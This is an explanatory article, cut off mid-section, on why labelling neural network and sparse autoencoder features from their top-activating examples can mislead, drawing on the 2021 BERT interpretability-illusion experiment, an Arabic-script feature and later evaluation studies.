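# Why the strongest examples of a neural network feature can mislead people and language models about what it means

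## How features are named from their strongest examples

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a neural network turns its input into its output. Much of this work is naming the network's internal units. A researcher finds the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and names the unit after what they have in common. If the ten strongest inputs are all sentences about skiing, the unit becomes "the skiing neuron". This is quick, and the names are often sensible. But the strongest inputs can suggest one clear concept that doesn't fit the rest of the unit's behaviour, which can lead both people and language models to choose the wrong name.

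### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation vector for each token. A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation is the number in that position for a given token.

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated concepts. Some are roughly monosemantic and respond to one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is hard to give a short name because it responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

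So researchers look for a better unit than the neuron. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that they treat as a unit of meaning. Each direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and the weights can be large, small or negative. A single neuron is the special case where only one weight is nonzero.

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activation vector as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. For each feature it computes

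f(x) = ReLU(w·x + b)

- x is the activation vector for one token.
- w is the feature's own list of weights, one for each position in x, and it sets which direction the feature picks up.
- The dot in w·x multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results.
- b is a constant that raises or lowers the bar which that sum has to clear.
- ReLU turns any negative result into zero and leaves positive results alone.

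Take w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5. For x = (2, 1) the feature's activation is 0.5. For x = (1, 1) the sum comes to −0.5, ReLU makes it zero, and the feature is silent. (Bricken and colleagues also subtract a fixed vector from x first, which amounts to a different b.)

The autoencoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to rebuild x. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total activation, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero on most tokens. In their main run, Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into 4,096 features, and their largest autoencoders had 131,072. A feature's activation range is the set of non-zero values it takes, from barely active up to its maximum.

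### From a corpus to a label

An autoencoder produces numbers and no names. With thousands or millions of features to name, researchers have settled on a fairly standard routine.

Researchers first run a large body of text through the model and record each feature's activation on every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens of web text, split into 256-token passages. Any one feature has an activation of zero on nearly all tokens.

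Next they sort the non-zero activations from highest to lowest and keep the top k, each with some surrounding text. These are the top-activating examples, and k is small. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the top ten sentences for each neuron of the language model BERT. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) report that the best-known automated method uses five excerpts and a popular method in vision uses 15 images.

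An explainer then reads the examples and writes a short description. For years the explainer was a person. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) reviews work in which human experts searched for patterns in the texts that most activated a language model's internal units. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 instead and published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Language models now write most descriptions because they cost so little to run. Paulo and colleagues put the price of describing a million features at $200. It is even cheaper to use no explainer. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each feature with the five distinct tokens that activated it most across about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text.

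The last step is to test the description. A scorer, again a person or a language model, gets the description without the activations and tries to predict where the feature is active. In the method that OpenAI introduced, the scorer guesses an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values. In a simpler test, the scorer only judges whether a passage activates the feature. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists a version with 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. The score is the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. A scorer that accepts 60 of the activating passages and rejects 90 of the non-activating ones gets 0.75, while random guessing gets about 0.5.

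A description's score depends a good deal on where the test passages come from. Neuronpedia's version takes them from ten levels of the activation range. According to Paulo and colleagues, the standard practice for the correlation score was to mix top-activating passages with random ones. Bricken and colleagues point out that, for a feature that is inactive on most text, this mixture mainly tests whether the scorer can tell large activations from zero. A description can pass that test and still be wrong about all the activations in between. OpenAI reports that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and says only that these descriptions account for most of the neurons' "top-activating behavior".

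The scores are also noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scoring with different random draws of activating examples. On the small model Pythia-160M, the choice of draw accounted for 59% of the variance in the correlation score. The type of autoencoder, which such scores are often meant to compare, accounted for less than 7%.

### How little of a feature the top shows

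Suppose a feature is active on one token in a thousand. In a corpus of 10 million tokens, it activates 10,000 times, so an explainer who reads the top 20 examples sees 0.2% of its activations.

The top 20 examples can mislead because of how they were chosen, not because there are only 20. If someone drew 20 of the 10,000 activations at random and all 20 were about skiing, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 86% of the activations are about skiing. They couldn't conclude this from the top 20, because those are the most extreme cases, and any number of the other 9,980 could be about something else.

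Showing the explainer more examples does not seem to help much. The software that Paulo and colleagues released shows it 40 by default, and *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) notes that tests of that software gave about the same results with anywhere from 10 to 60 examples.

People start with the strongest examples partly because they are easy to collect and read. A program can find them in one pass over the corpus by keeping a running list of the largest values, and 20 short excerpts take a minute or two to read. The strongest examples also tend to look consistent. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) acknowledge that reading only the highest activations removes some complexity and so makes interpretation manageable, although they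 argue for looking at lower activations.

The better argument for naming features from their strongest examples is that strong activations tend to change the model's output more than weak ones, so their meaning matters more. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, this follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because a feature's contribution to the output scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. They think it is likely true of deeper models too, but admit that they have no conclusive argument.

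Even if a few strong activations matter more individually, they can account for little of a neuron's total effect. Oikarinen and Weng switched off the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and measured how much the classifier's performance changed on each image. The 15 images that activated a neuron most made up 0.03% of the test set and accounted for an average of 0.258% of the neuron's total effect. That is more than eight times their share of the test set, but over 99% of the effect was on images that someone looking only at the top 15 would never see.

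Much current work still labels features from their strongest examples. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* remarks that most automated labelling methods give the language model only the top activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use tools, describes retrieving top-activating examples as collecting "the strongest evidence" for a feature. Bricken and colleagues instead sampled the whole activation range in bands of equal width (interval sampling), and Paulo and colleagues sampled it in groups of equal size (quantile sampling). Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the top examples alone are often more concise and specific, and accurate about those examples, but miss the feature's full distribution.

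### How a label from the top can fail

The main problem is that weaker activations of the same feature may show other concepts. Oikarinen and Weng describe a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who looked only at the top examples would call it a snow neuron and miss the animals. Bricken and colleagues note more generally that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to a person who reads only their top examples. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that when a feature has several patterns of activation, its description largely depends on which pattern happened to appear among the top examples.

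Autoencoder features are designed to be more monosemantic than neurons, so they should suffer less from this problem. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) suggests that highly activating inputs alone may describe these features better than they describe neurons. But the strongest examples can still mislead. *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a language model that read the top five examples of one autoencoder feature and labelled it as being about Redbubble, a print-on-demand marketplace. The top three examples discuss selling on Redbubble, but the fourth looks like a honey shop's FAQ page, the seventh is a note about a software bug fix, and the eighth is an article about an Indian forest bandit. This is a single case from an informal experiment, picked because two labelling methods disagreed about it.

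A similar problem arises when the dataset changes, because a feature's strongest examples in one corpus can be quite different from those in another. The standard example is neuron 221 of BERT, whose strongest sentences ask about the meaning of songs in one dataset and recount dated historical events in another. The two problems are related because, if two corpora in which the neuron reaches different maximum values were pooled, the top examples from the corpus with the lower maximum would fall somewhere in the middle of the combined range, where a reader of top examples would not look.

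Another related problem is that a feature can fail to activate when its concept is present. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for Arabic script did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe a known cause called feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays off because a narrower one such as "algebra" activates instead.

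Tian and colleagues also measured how often features fail to fire on texts that resemble their activating examples. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating examples, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not seem to explain these failures. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the original examples, against 83% for real activating texts. The true share of features with this problem could be higher or lower, because the researchers had first dropped rare features and those that failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

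Two measures distinguish these problems. Specificity is the share of a feature's activations on which the named concept is present, and sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature activates. (Search engineers call these precision and recall, and "specificity" means something else in medical statistics.) If a corpus mentions skiing 50 times and a feature activates 40 times, 30 of them on skiing, its specificity is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its sensitivity is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If the ten strongest activations are all on skiing, a person who reads only those would put the specificity at 100%, because the ten activations on other subjects are further down the list. Even the full list would not include the 20 mentions of skiing on which the feature did not activate.

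## The BERT experiment of 2021

The example of neuron 221 comes from an experiment on BERT, which Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined whether individual neurons in BERT had meanings that a person could recognise. Many seemed to within any one dataset, but those meanings often did not hold when the researchers looked up the same neurons in a second dataset.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the smaller "base" version of BERT, in which each layer outputs 768 numbers per token. BERT puts a special marker at the start of each input, and researchers often treat the marker's final vector as a summary of the whole sentence. They analysed this vector, so each sentence has 768 activations, one per neuron. Unlike the activations of sparse autoencoder features, these are almost never zero and can be negative.

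The researchers computed this vector for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, a question-answering test built on Wikipedia passages, ordinary Wikipedia text, and books. For a given neuron, they took the top ten sentences from each corpus. The corpora average about 156,000 sentences each, so ten sentences are roughly 0.006% of an average corpus.

### One neuron, three descriptions

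Neuron 221's top sentences from Quora are questions about songs, those from Wikipedia describe dated events, and those from novels tend to show someone taking an object out of a container. A researcher who had only the Quora data would have called it a song neuron and found no sign of a problem in the ten sentences.

Neuron 221 is a clear case, but not an isolated one. Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They found some pattern in about 80% of the top-ten sets, which would be a little over three of the four sets per neuron, on average. If both figures describe the same kind of neuron, the pattern usually changed from one corpus to another.

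In a follow-up study, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) take this to mean that none of the patterns reflects what a neuron encodes. The evidence doesn't go that far, because neuron 221 might respond to songs, dates and containers alike, with each corpus showing whichever of these activates it most strongly there. "Song neuron" is a bad label on either interpretation, and ten sentences per corpus are too few to tell which one is right.

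The choice of text for inspecting neuron 221 misled people. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, instead cites the experiment to support the point that a model is unlikely to represent concepts missing from its training data, so descriptions can't go beyond that data. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why people misread the neuron. BERT's training text came from Wikipedia and books, and the neuron's pattern also differed between those two sources.

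### Patterns in random directions

People can easily find a theme in ten sentences if they are looking for one, so the researchers needed to know how often people would find a pattern in random sentences. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top-activating sentences or random ones. They judged whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern, meaning a single property such as a topic, similar length or similar wording.

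The third kind of set contained the ten sentences that scored highest on a random direction, which is a combination of all 768 neurons with random weights. A random direction gives every sentence a score, just as a neuron does, but its weights were not learned in BERT's training.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey that describes the experiment, points out that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. The intervals below treat each set as an independent draw, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

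| What selected the ten sentences | Sets | Sets with a pattern | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 61% to 91% |
| A random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 66% to 91% |
| Chance alone | 29 | 4 (14%) | 6% to 31% |

The first and last rows show that a pattern turned up almost six times as often in a neuron's top sentences as in random sentences. From that comparison alone, researchers would have concluded that most of BERT's neurons encode something a person can recognise.

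In the middle row, random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of the network. The sentences do have something in common, but so do the top sentences for almost any direction in the same space.

Other branches of interpretability use similar checks. Vijayakumar describes a study in which Alammar trained one classifier to predict parts of speech from a network's activations and another to predict randomly assigned tags. Comparing their accuracy shows how much comes from the network and how much from the classifier. Random directions provide the same kind of control for top-activating examples, and later researchers extended this control to whole networks with random weights.

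A random direction in a trained network may still have meaning. It mixes all 768 neurons, and BERT's training has arranged the space those neurons span, so the direction could reflect real concepts. That doesn't make the labels accurate, however. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, combinations of neurons are subject to the same illusion as single neurons, appearing to encode one simple concept when they encode something far more complex.

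The sample is also too small to show that neurons and random directions are equally good. The data fit a true difference of about 20 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed it if neurons were somewhat more meaningful. But it does rule out the assumption that a random direction would have produced gibberish.

### Where the patterns come from

The authors give three causes for the illusion. One is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's space.

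Someone reading a map could make the same mistake. The northernmost towns in Italy are in the Alps, while the northernmost towns in Australia are in the tropics. Someone with only a map of Italy might correctly see that its northernmost towns are in the mountains but wrongly conclude that "north" means mountains. Someone with only a map of Australia might make the same error and conclude that it means heat.

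Quora questions differ from encyclopaedia articles and fiction in length, style and subject, and BERT places them in different parts of its representation space. A neuron is one axis of that space, so the sentences that activate it most in a corpus are those at the edge of the corpus's region along that axis. The kind of sentence found there varies between corpora.

Unusual sentences make this worse, because a point far from all the others can be the furthest one in many directions at once. The most outlying 1% of the Quora sentences supplied 48% of the top activations, so anyone reading the top examples of many neurons in that corpus would keep seeing sentences from the same small group. The illusion remained after the researchers removed the outliers, so outliers were not the whole explanation.

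A second cause is that sentences close together in BERT's space tend to be similar, and a neuron's top ten sentences are often close together. It isn't obvious that they should be, because two sentences can both be extreme on one coordinate and differ on the other 767. But Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a locality score, which is higher when sentences lie closer to one another. The score was 0.026 for the top-activating sentences, against a baseline of 0.010.

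This also explains the results for random directions. On a map, the towns furthest in any direction will probably be near each other and share a climate, even if that direction had no meaning beforehand.

The third cause is that annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. They saw one in 14% of the random sentence sets. At that rate, they would have seen patterns in three or four of the 25 neuron sets by chance, but they saw them in 20. This error can therefore explain only a small part of the result. Most of the time the annotators were right that the sentences were alike, but it would be a mistake to draw a conclusion about the neuron from that similarity.

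### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Sometimes a neuron's label does hold up elsewhere, and the paper offers three terms for how far a concept extends.

- A **global concept** is one that a direction follows in any text. Moving along the direction changes the concept in the same way whatever corpus the sentences come from.
- A **dataset-level concept** is one that a direction follows within one corpus but not in others.
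- A **local concept** belongs to one small part of the space. The sentences there share a theme, but no direction follows that theme through the rest of the corpus.

The ten top sentences for neuron 221 would look the same whether its song label described a dataset-level concept or a local one. If songs become steadily more common in the Quora questions as the neuron's activation rises, the concept is dataset-level, and the label is useful only within Quora. If a cluster of song questions happens to sit at the edge of the Quora region, the concept is local, and the label fails even within Quora as soon as activations drop a little.

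To look for global concepts, the researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation. They then counted how often a token appeared in each group and checked whether the counts rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. If "song" appeared 10, 20, 40, 70 and 120 times in the five groups, it would pass for that corpus. Only 1.9% of neuron-token pairs passed in all four corpora.

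That share is small but much larger than chance would produce, so some directions in BERT do seem to track something across all four kinds of text. Five different counts can be ordered in 120 ways, and only two of those rise or fall steadily. A token unrelated to the neuron would therefore pass in a single corpus about 1.7% of the time, and in four unrelated corpora less than once in ten million tries. Tied counts and similarities between the corpora would raise the chance of passing in all four, but hardly to one in fifty.

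The test could also have missed many global concepts. It counts tokens, so a concept that people express in varied words would be hard to detect. A pair also fails if a single chance reversal occurs between neighbouring groups in one corpus, which happens easily with rare tokens. The 1.9% covers only steady trends in single tokens, so it doesn't measure the share of BERT's neurons that have a stable meaning.

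The authors advise testing any description on more than one dataset. Shi and colleagues agree that this can expose a description that fits only one corpus, but note that it doesn't show whether the model uses the direction. A description could hold in every corpus and still concern something with no effect on the output. To test for an effect, a researcher would have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

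### How far the result reaches

The experiment was small. Two annotators judged 25 neuron sets, and BERT's final layer has 768 neurons. Shi and colleagues describe the sets as 25 coordinates, but between five and eight come from each corpus, so they appear to be 25 pairings of a neuron with a corpus, and the number of different neurons may be lower than 25. With so few sets, a handful of different judgements would have changed the percentages noticeably.

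The main results also come from a single layer. The paper mentions brief checks of layers 2 and 7 that found something similar, but these did not repeat the full experiment.

The experiment was also limited by its use of one vector for a whole sentence. Most later work records an activation for each token, so the explainer can see which word activated the feature. The BERT annotators saw ten complete sentences without this information. They could settle on the topic, the grammar, the length or a repeated word, and the more properties there are to choose from, the easier it is to find one that ten sentences share. The illusion may be weaker when the explainer can see the exact token, but this experiment did not test that.

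The random-direction result depends on where in the network the activations come from. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) distinguish between two kinds of place in a transformer, the type of network BERT is. The first is the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer. In theory its individual coordinates have no special role, because you could rotate all the axes, make the opposite rotation in the weights that read the vector, and get exactly the same output. The second is the inside of the feed-forward (MLP) layers, where the network applies a function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately. A rotation there would change the output, so it is at least plausible that features line up with those coordinates.

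The vector that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied is the output of a layer, so it is more like the first kind. On that theory, its 768 coordinates should be no more meaningful than random directions, and 80% against 82% is close to what one would expect. However, Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that coordinates of this kind are somewhat special, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. An effect this modest would not show up in a comparison of 25 sets with 33.

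For this reason, the BERT result shouldn't be applied directly to feed-forward neurons or to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are directions picked out by a training procedure. Both might do much better than random directions, but this still has to be tested by comparing them, because a convincing set of top examples doesn't show it.

The study compared the top-activating sentences from one dataset with those from another, and did not ask annotators to read sentences from the middle of a neuron's activation range. A program counted tokens at every level of activation, but nobody tried to describe what the middle groups were about. So the experiment shows that a label from the top of one corpus often fails at the top of another. It doesn't show how far down the ranking a label holds within a single corpus, although the idea of a local concept suggests that it may sometimes not hold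 very far.

### Later studies of BERT and other models

Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the experiment on a later language model, with several corpora, blind annotators and random directions. Shi and colleagues still rely on the 2021 figures when they discuss top-activating examples in 2026. Later related studies test parts of the argument or try to avoid the problem it describes.

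Baeumel and colleagues studied the same version of BERT without using datasets. They took 924 neurons, about a tenth of those in each of the model's 12 layers, and searched for the input, not necessarily a real word, that would activate each one most. They started with random numbers in place of a word and adjusted them step by step to raise the neuron's activation.

These artificial inputs produced an average activation of 42.5. When each neuron was instead given the word in BERT's vocabulary that activated it most, the average was 1.28, about 3% as much. The artificial inputs didn't resemble real words. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. For comparison, "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67 in BERT's space, and "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the artificial input was not the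 word that activated the neuron most.

Larger groups of neurons did better. For each of 100 words, the researchers took the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's own maximum, and searched for an input that would activate the whole group. With groups of ten, the original word was never the closest word to the input they found. With groups of 250, it was the closest in 67% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that this test is somewhat circular, because they used the word to choose the group and then checked whether the group led back to the word. But the test was circular in the same way for groups of ten, and those failed.

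This supports the suspicion that a single BERT neuron is the wrong unit to name, at least if the name is a single word. It is weaker evidence about top-activating examples. BERT never receives the artificial inputs in normal use, and Baeumel and colleagues accept that some of them may be meaningless and exploit quirks of the network. The real words that activate a neuron are no less informative about its behaviour on real text because it could in principle reach 42.5. Baeumel and colleagues also tested words one at a time, without any surrounding sentence.

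Other research on BERT seems at first to suggest the opposite. Vijayakumar reviews work by Dai and colleagues, who looked for "knowledge neurons" that express particular facts. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word, estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer, and kept only the neurons that recurred across enough of the prompts about the same fact. These neurons appeared to have quite specific roles.

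The two findings can both be true. Dai and colleagues studied neurons inside the feed-forward layers, where there is more reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. They looked for a few specialised neurons, chosen for their effect on the model's answer, which tells us little about a typical neuron. They also required each neuron to recur across prompts, which helps a little with the problem found in 2021 because it excludes neurons tied to one phrasing.

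*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses the illusion directly. It studies neurons that push a model towards predicting one particular token, and argues that they are likely to behave consistently whatever the context. Its examples come from the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, and each set of top examples includes text from at least two of them. This is better than using one narrow corpus, but it shows only that the pattern isn't unique to one source. Even when corpora are pooled, a different pattern can still appear among examples that activate the neuron less strongly. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur and leaves activations below the maximum for future work.

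The dependence on datasets also occurs in image models. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) lists it among the known problems of explaining a neuron through the samples that activate it strongly. Another listed problem is that a neuron that seems to detect planes may really be detecting planes in the sky, and it's impossible to tell which from a dataset in which planes are nearly always in the sky.

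Researchers continued to judge neurons by their top examples after the 2021 paper, even some who were careful in other ways. Elhage and colleagues compared two designs of language model by showing evaluators about 20 snippets on which a neuron fired strongly. The evaluators didn't know which model the neuron came from, and they marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. After publication, Elhage and colleagues added a warning that they had become more pessimistic about this measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt it.

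## What weaker activations show

Bricken and colleagues had the same doubt about top examples, but didn't estimate how many neurons have other meanings at weaker activations. That estimate requires checking thousands of weak activations for the named concept, which is too many for a person to read. Some of the clearest evidence therefore comes from concepts that a program can recognise.

### A feature for Arabic script

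One feature in Bricken and colleagues' main run fires on text in Arabic script, which Persian and Urdu also use. A program can easily detect the script because Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, gives Arabic letters their own ranges of numbers.

The researchers' test gives a string of text s the score

log( P(s | Arabic) / P(s) )

This compares how likely the string is in Arabic-script text with how likely it is in the dataset as a whole. By Bayes' rule, P(s | Arabic) equals P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic). The two P(s) terms cancel, leaving

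log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) )

The lower term is the share of the dataset in Arabic script, about 0.13%. The upper term depends on the characters in the string.

- If they all come from Arabic blocks, P(Arabic | s) is 1. The string is then about 770 times as likely in Arabic text as in the dataset at large, and the score is positive.
- If any of them comes from elsewhere, P(Arabic | s) is one in ten billion, and the score is far below zero.
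- Some tokens encode only part of a character. The tokenizer splits the letter ث, for example, into two tokens. For these, the researchers sample places where the token occurs and use the fraction that belong to Arabic script.

A feature can also respond to the text before a token, so the researchers score strings of different lengths that end at the token and keep the highest score. They can then work out how much of the text is Arabic at each activation level.

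| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Relative to the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% | 1× |
| Feature barely active | 25% | about 190× |
| Feature active at any level | 81% | about 620× |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | about 750× |

This feature's specificity for Arabic is 81% over the whole activation range, and when the feature is barely active, three in four activations are on something else. Someone who read only the top examples would expect the name "Arabic feature" to be right almost every time. Even among the weakest activations, Arabic is about 190 times as common as in the dataset, so a weak activation is still evidence of Arabic, but it isn't reliable for any single token.

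Some of the mix of text that weakly activates a feature depends on the training run. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model that differed only in its random starting weights, and trained an autoencoder on that one too. It had a very similar Arabic feature (correlation 0.91), which was more specific to Arabic than the first at activations between 0 and 1.

Arabic is much harder to find in the model's neurons. The researchers checked the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons, about 10,000 in all, and found only one in Arabic. The neuron that best matched the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. The model clearly used what it had learned about Arabic, because switching the feature off made its predictions of Arabic text worse. A researcher who had read the top examples of every neuron would have seen almost no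 sign that the model had learned anything about Arabic.

### When the test misses the concept

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check on a feature for DNA sequences. Their test models DNA as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with a probability of 1/4, and compares a string's probability under that model with its probability in the dataset. It uses two or more tokens together, because a single token such as CAT could also be an English word. Above an activation of 6, all ten randomly chosen examples were DNA. At lower activations, the test often classified the text as not DNA.

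The researchers read a sample of the mismatches and found that the feature was right in all but two. The test was too strict, and even a space between groups of letters, as in "TGG AGT", was enough to fail it. The feature also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", where 5' usually marks one end of a DNA strand. The punctuation isn't DNA itself but comes just before it, and the model predicted the following letters less well with the feature switched off.

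A test can also be too broad. For a feature that fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, the correlation between test and feature was only 0.38. The researchers attribute this mostly to the test, which also accepts hexadecimal strings, although a different feature handles those. A Hebrew feature had mismatches with its test even among strong activations, and many of these mismatches seem to be spaces and punctuation that Hebrew shares with other scripts.

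The Arabic test has the same weakness with shared punctuation, so the true share of Arabic text at low activations may be higher than 25%. More generally, when a weak activation doesn't fit a feature's label, either the label or the test may be wrong, and someone has to read the examples to find out which.

Bricken and colleagues also say they picked these features because they were easy to analyse. The percentages for Arabic and DNA may not be typical of features for subjects such as fantasy games, because nobody can write a ten-line test for text about those.

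### Finding the odd one out

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) examined weak activations without using a label or an automatic test for the concept. They trained autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and sorted each feature's activations by strength into ten groups of equal size (deciles). Each question shows four passages from one decile and an intruder, which is a passage that does not activate the feature. Highlights mark the tokens that activated the feature in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. A person or a language model then tries to pick the intruder. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

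If the four real examples have something in common, the intruder should be easy to find. Accuracy at finding it therefore measures how similar a feature's examples are at a given activation strength, even if no one can describe what they share.

The authors answered questions about 56 features and were right 65% of the time, or 78% for the highest deciles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions about the same features and usually did worse than the authors, but ranked the features in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.85). Accuracy was up to 20% higher on the highest decile than on the weakest activations, but accuracy on the weakest was still well above guessing.

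Features varied widely around this average. A third scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, which is not much better than chance. The most interpretable features stayed above 75% accuracy even in the lower deciles. This is partly because features were grouped by their average accuracy, and a feature can't have a high average if it does badly at most strengths. But the grouping doesn't guarantee the result, since a feature could score 100% in eight deciles, do no better than chance in the other two, and still average 84%. For the best features, then, weak activations do have something in common.

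Weaker examples might not have the same thing in common as the strongest ones. Oikarinen and Weng's snow-and-dogs neuron could get a perfect score in every decile, because the four snow pictures would match each other and so would the four dog pictures.

Paulo and Belrose therefore ran another version of the test in which all five passages activate the feature but one comes from a different decile. If the feature responded to the same thing at every strength, nobody could tell which passage was different. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, identified the different passage 51% of the time when four passages came from the highest decile and one from the lowest. This suggests that weak examples often look different from strong ones.

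When four of the passages were weak examples and the odd one out was strong, Llama's accuracy fell to about 13%, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the weak examples are only loosely related, so the strong one looks like the most typical of the set and Llama picks one of the others.

The authors conclude that most of these features can't be both monosemantic and all-or-nothing. A feature could still have a single meaning that comes in degrees. For example, a feature for anger might fire weakly on annoyance and strongly on rage, and a reader could tell the two apart although the concept is the same. But if so, a strong intruder among weak examples should be about as easy to spot as a weak one among strong examples, and it wasn't. The experiment shows that examples change as activation falls, but not how often they change to an unrelated subject.

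### Where each concept sits in the range

You can also start from known concepts and measure how strongly a neuron responds to each. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) did this with five labelled datasets, including news stories in four categories (world, sports, business and science). They recorded the distribution of each neuron's activations for each category, then measured how far apart the distributions were.

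For k concepts, their separability score for one neuron is

D = √( (H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k )

Here fᵢ is the distribution of the neuron's activations for concept i, and M is the average of the k distributions. H is entropy, which measures a distribution's uncertainty in bits. D is 0 if the neuron responds identically to all the concepts and 1 if its activations for different concepts never overlap.

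Suppose a neuron's activation is always low, medium or high. On sports stories it is low half the time and medium half the time, and on science stories it is medium half the time and high half the time. Each distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, and the average of the two distributions has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so D is √(1.5 − 1), or about 0.71.

Autoencoder features scored higher than neurons on every dataset. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, the average score on the news stories was 0.37 for neurons, 0.65 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. The gain was smallest on a dataset of emotions, where neurons scored 0.32 and the two autoencoders scored 0.43 and 0.45.

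The score can be high for two opposite reasons, so a high score doesn't show that autoencoder features are safe to name from their top examples. A feature might respond only to sports, or it might respond to sports at activations around 50 and to science at around 100. A person who reads the top examples of the second feature will see only science. If the activations for the two concepts overlapped completely, the score would be near zero, but the top examples would contain both concepts and the reader would notice.

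Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that a neuron with well-separated concepts may still count as monosemantic. This makes sense for their purpose of removing one concept from a model with little damage to the others, because they can suppress only the activations in that concept's part of the range. But such a neuron is about the worst case for someone choosing a name from the top 20 examples.

Part of the improvement may come from how rarely autoencoder features fire. The score is 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations belong to one concept, and a feature that fires on only a few stories has a good chance of meeting that condition by luck.

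A simpler measure in the same study suggests that autoencoders reduce but don't eliminate the sharing of units between concepts. The researchers took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of these units were common to all four in the original model, compared with about 18% in the smaller autoencoder.

### Ranking weak, medium and strong examples

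The largest study of the question is Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026). They reason that because researchers explain a model's output by crediting parts of it to individual features, each feature should be an "atomic interpretable unit", meaning one that needs no further breaking down. In a good set, features and concepts would match one to one, with every concept covered, no feature unused, and only a few features active at a time.

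One way to test whether a feature represents a single concept is to have a language model describe it from a small set of high-activation examples. A language model acting as judge then gets the description and three new examples, one each with low, medium and high activation, and ranks the examples by how strongly they activate the feature. The ranking counts as correct only if the whole order is right, so random guessing succeeds about 17% of the time.

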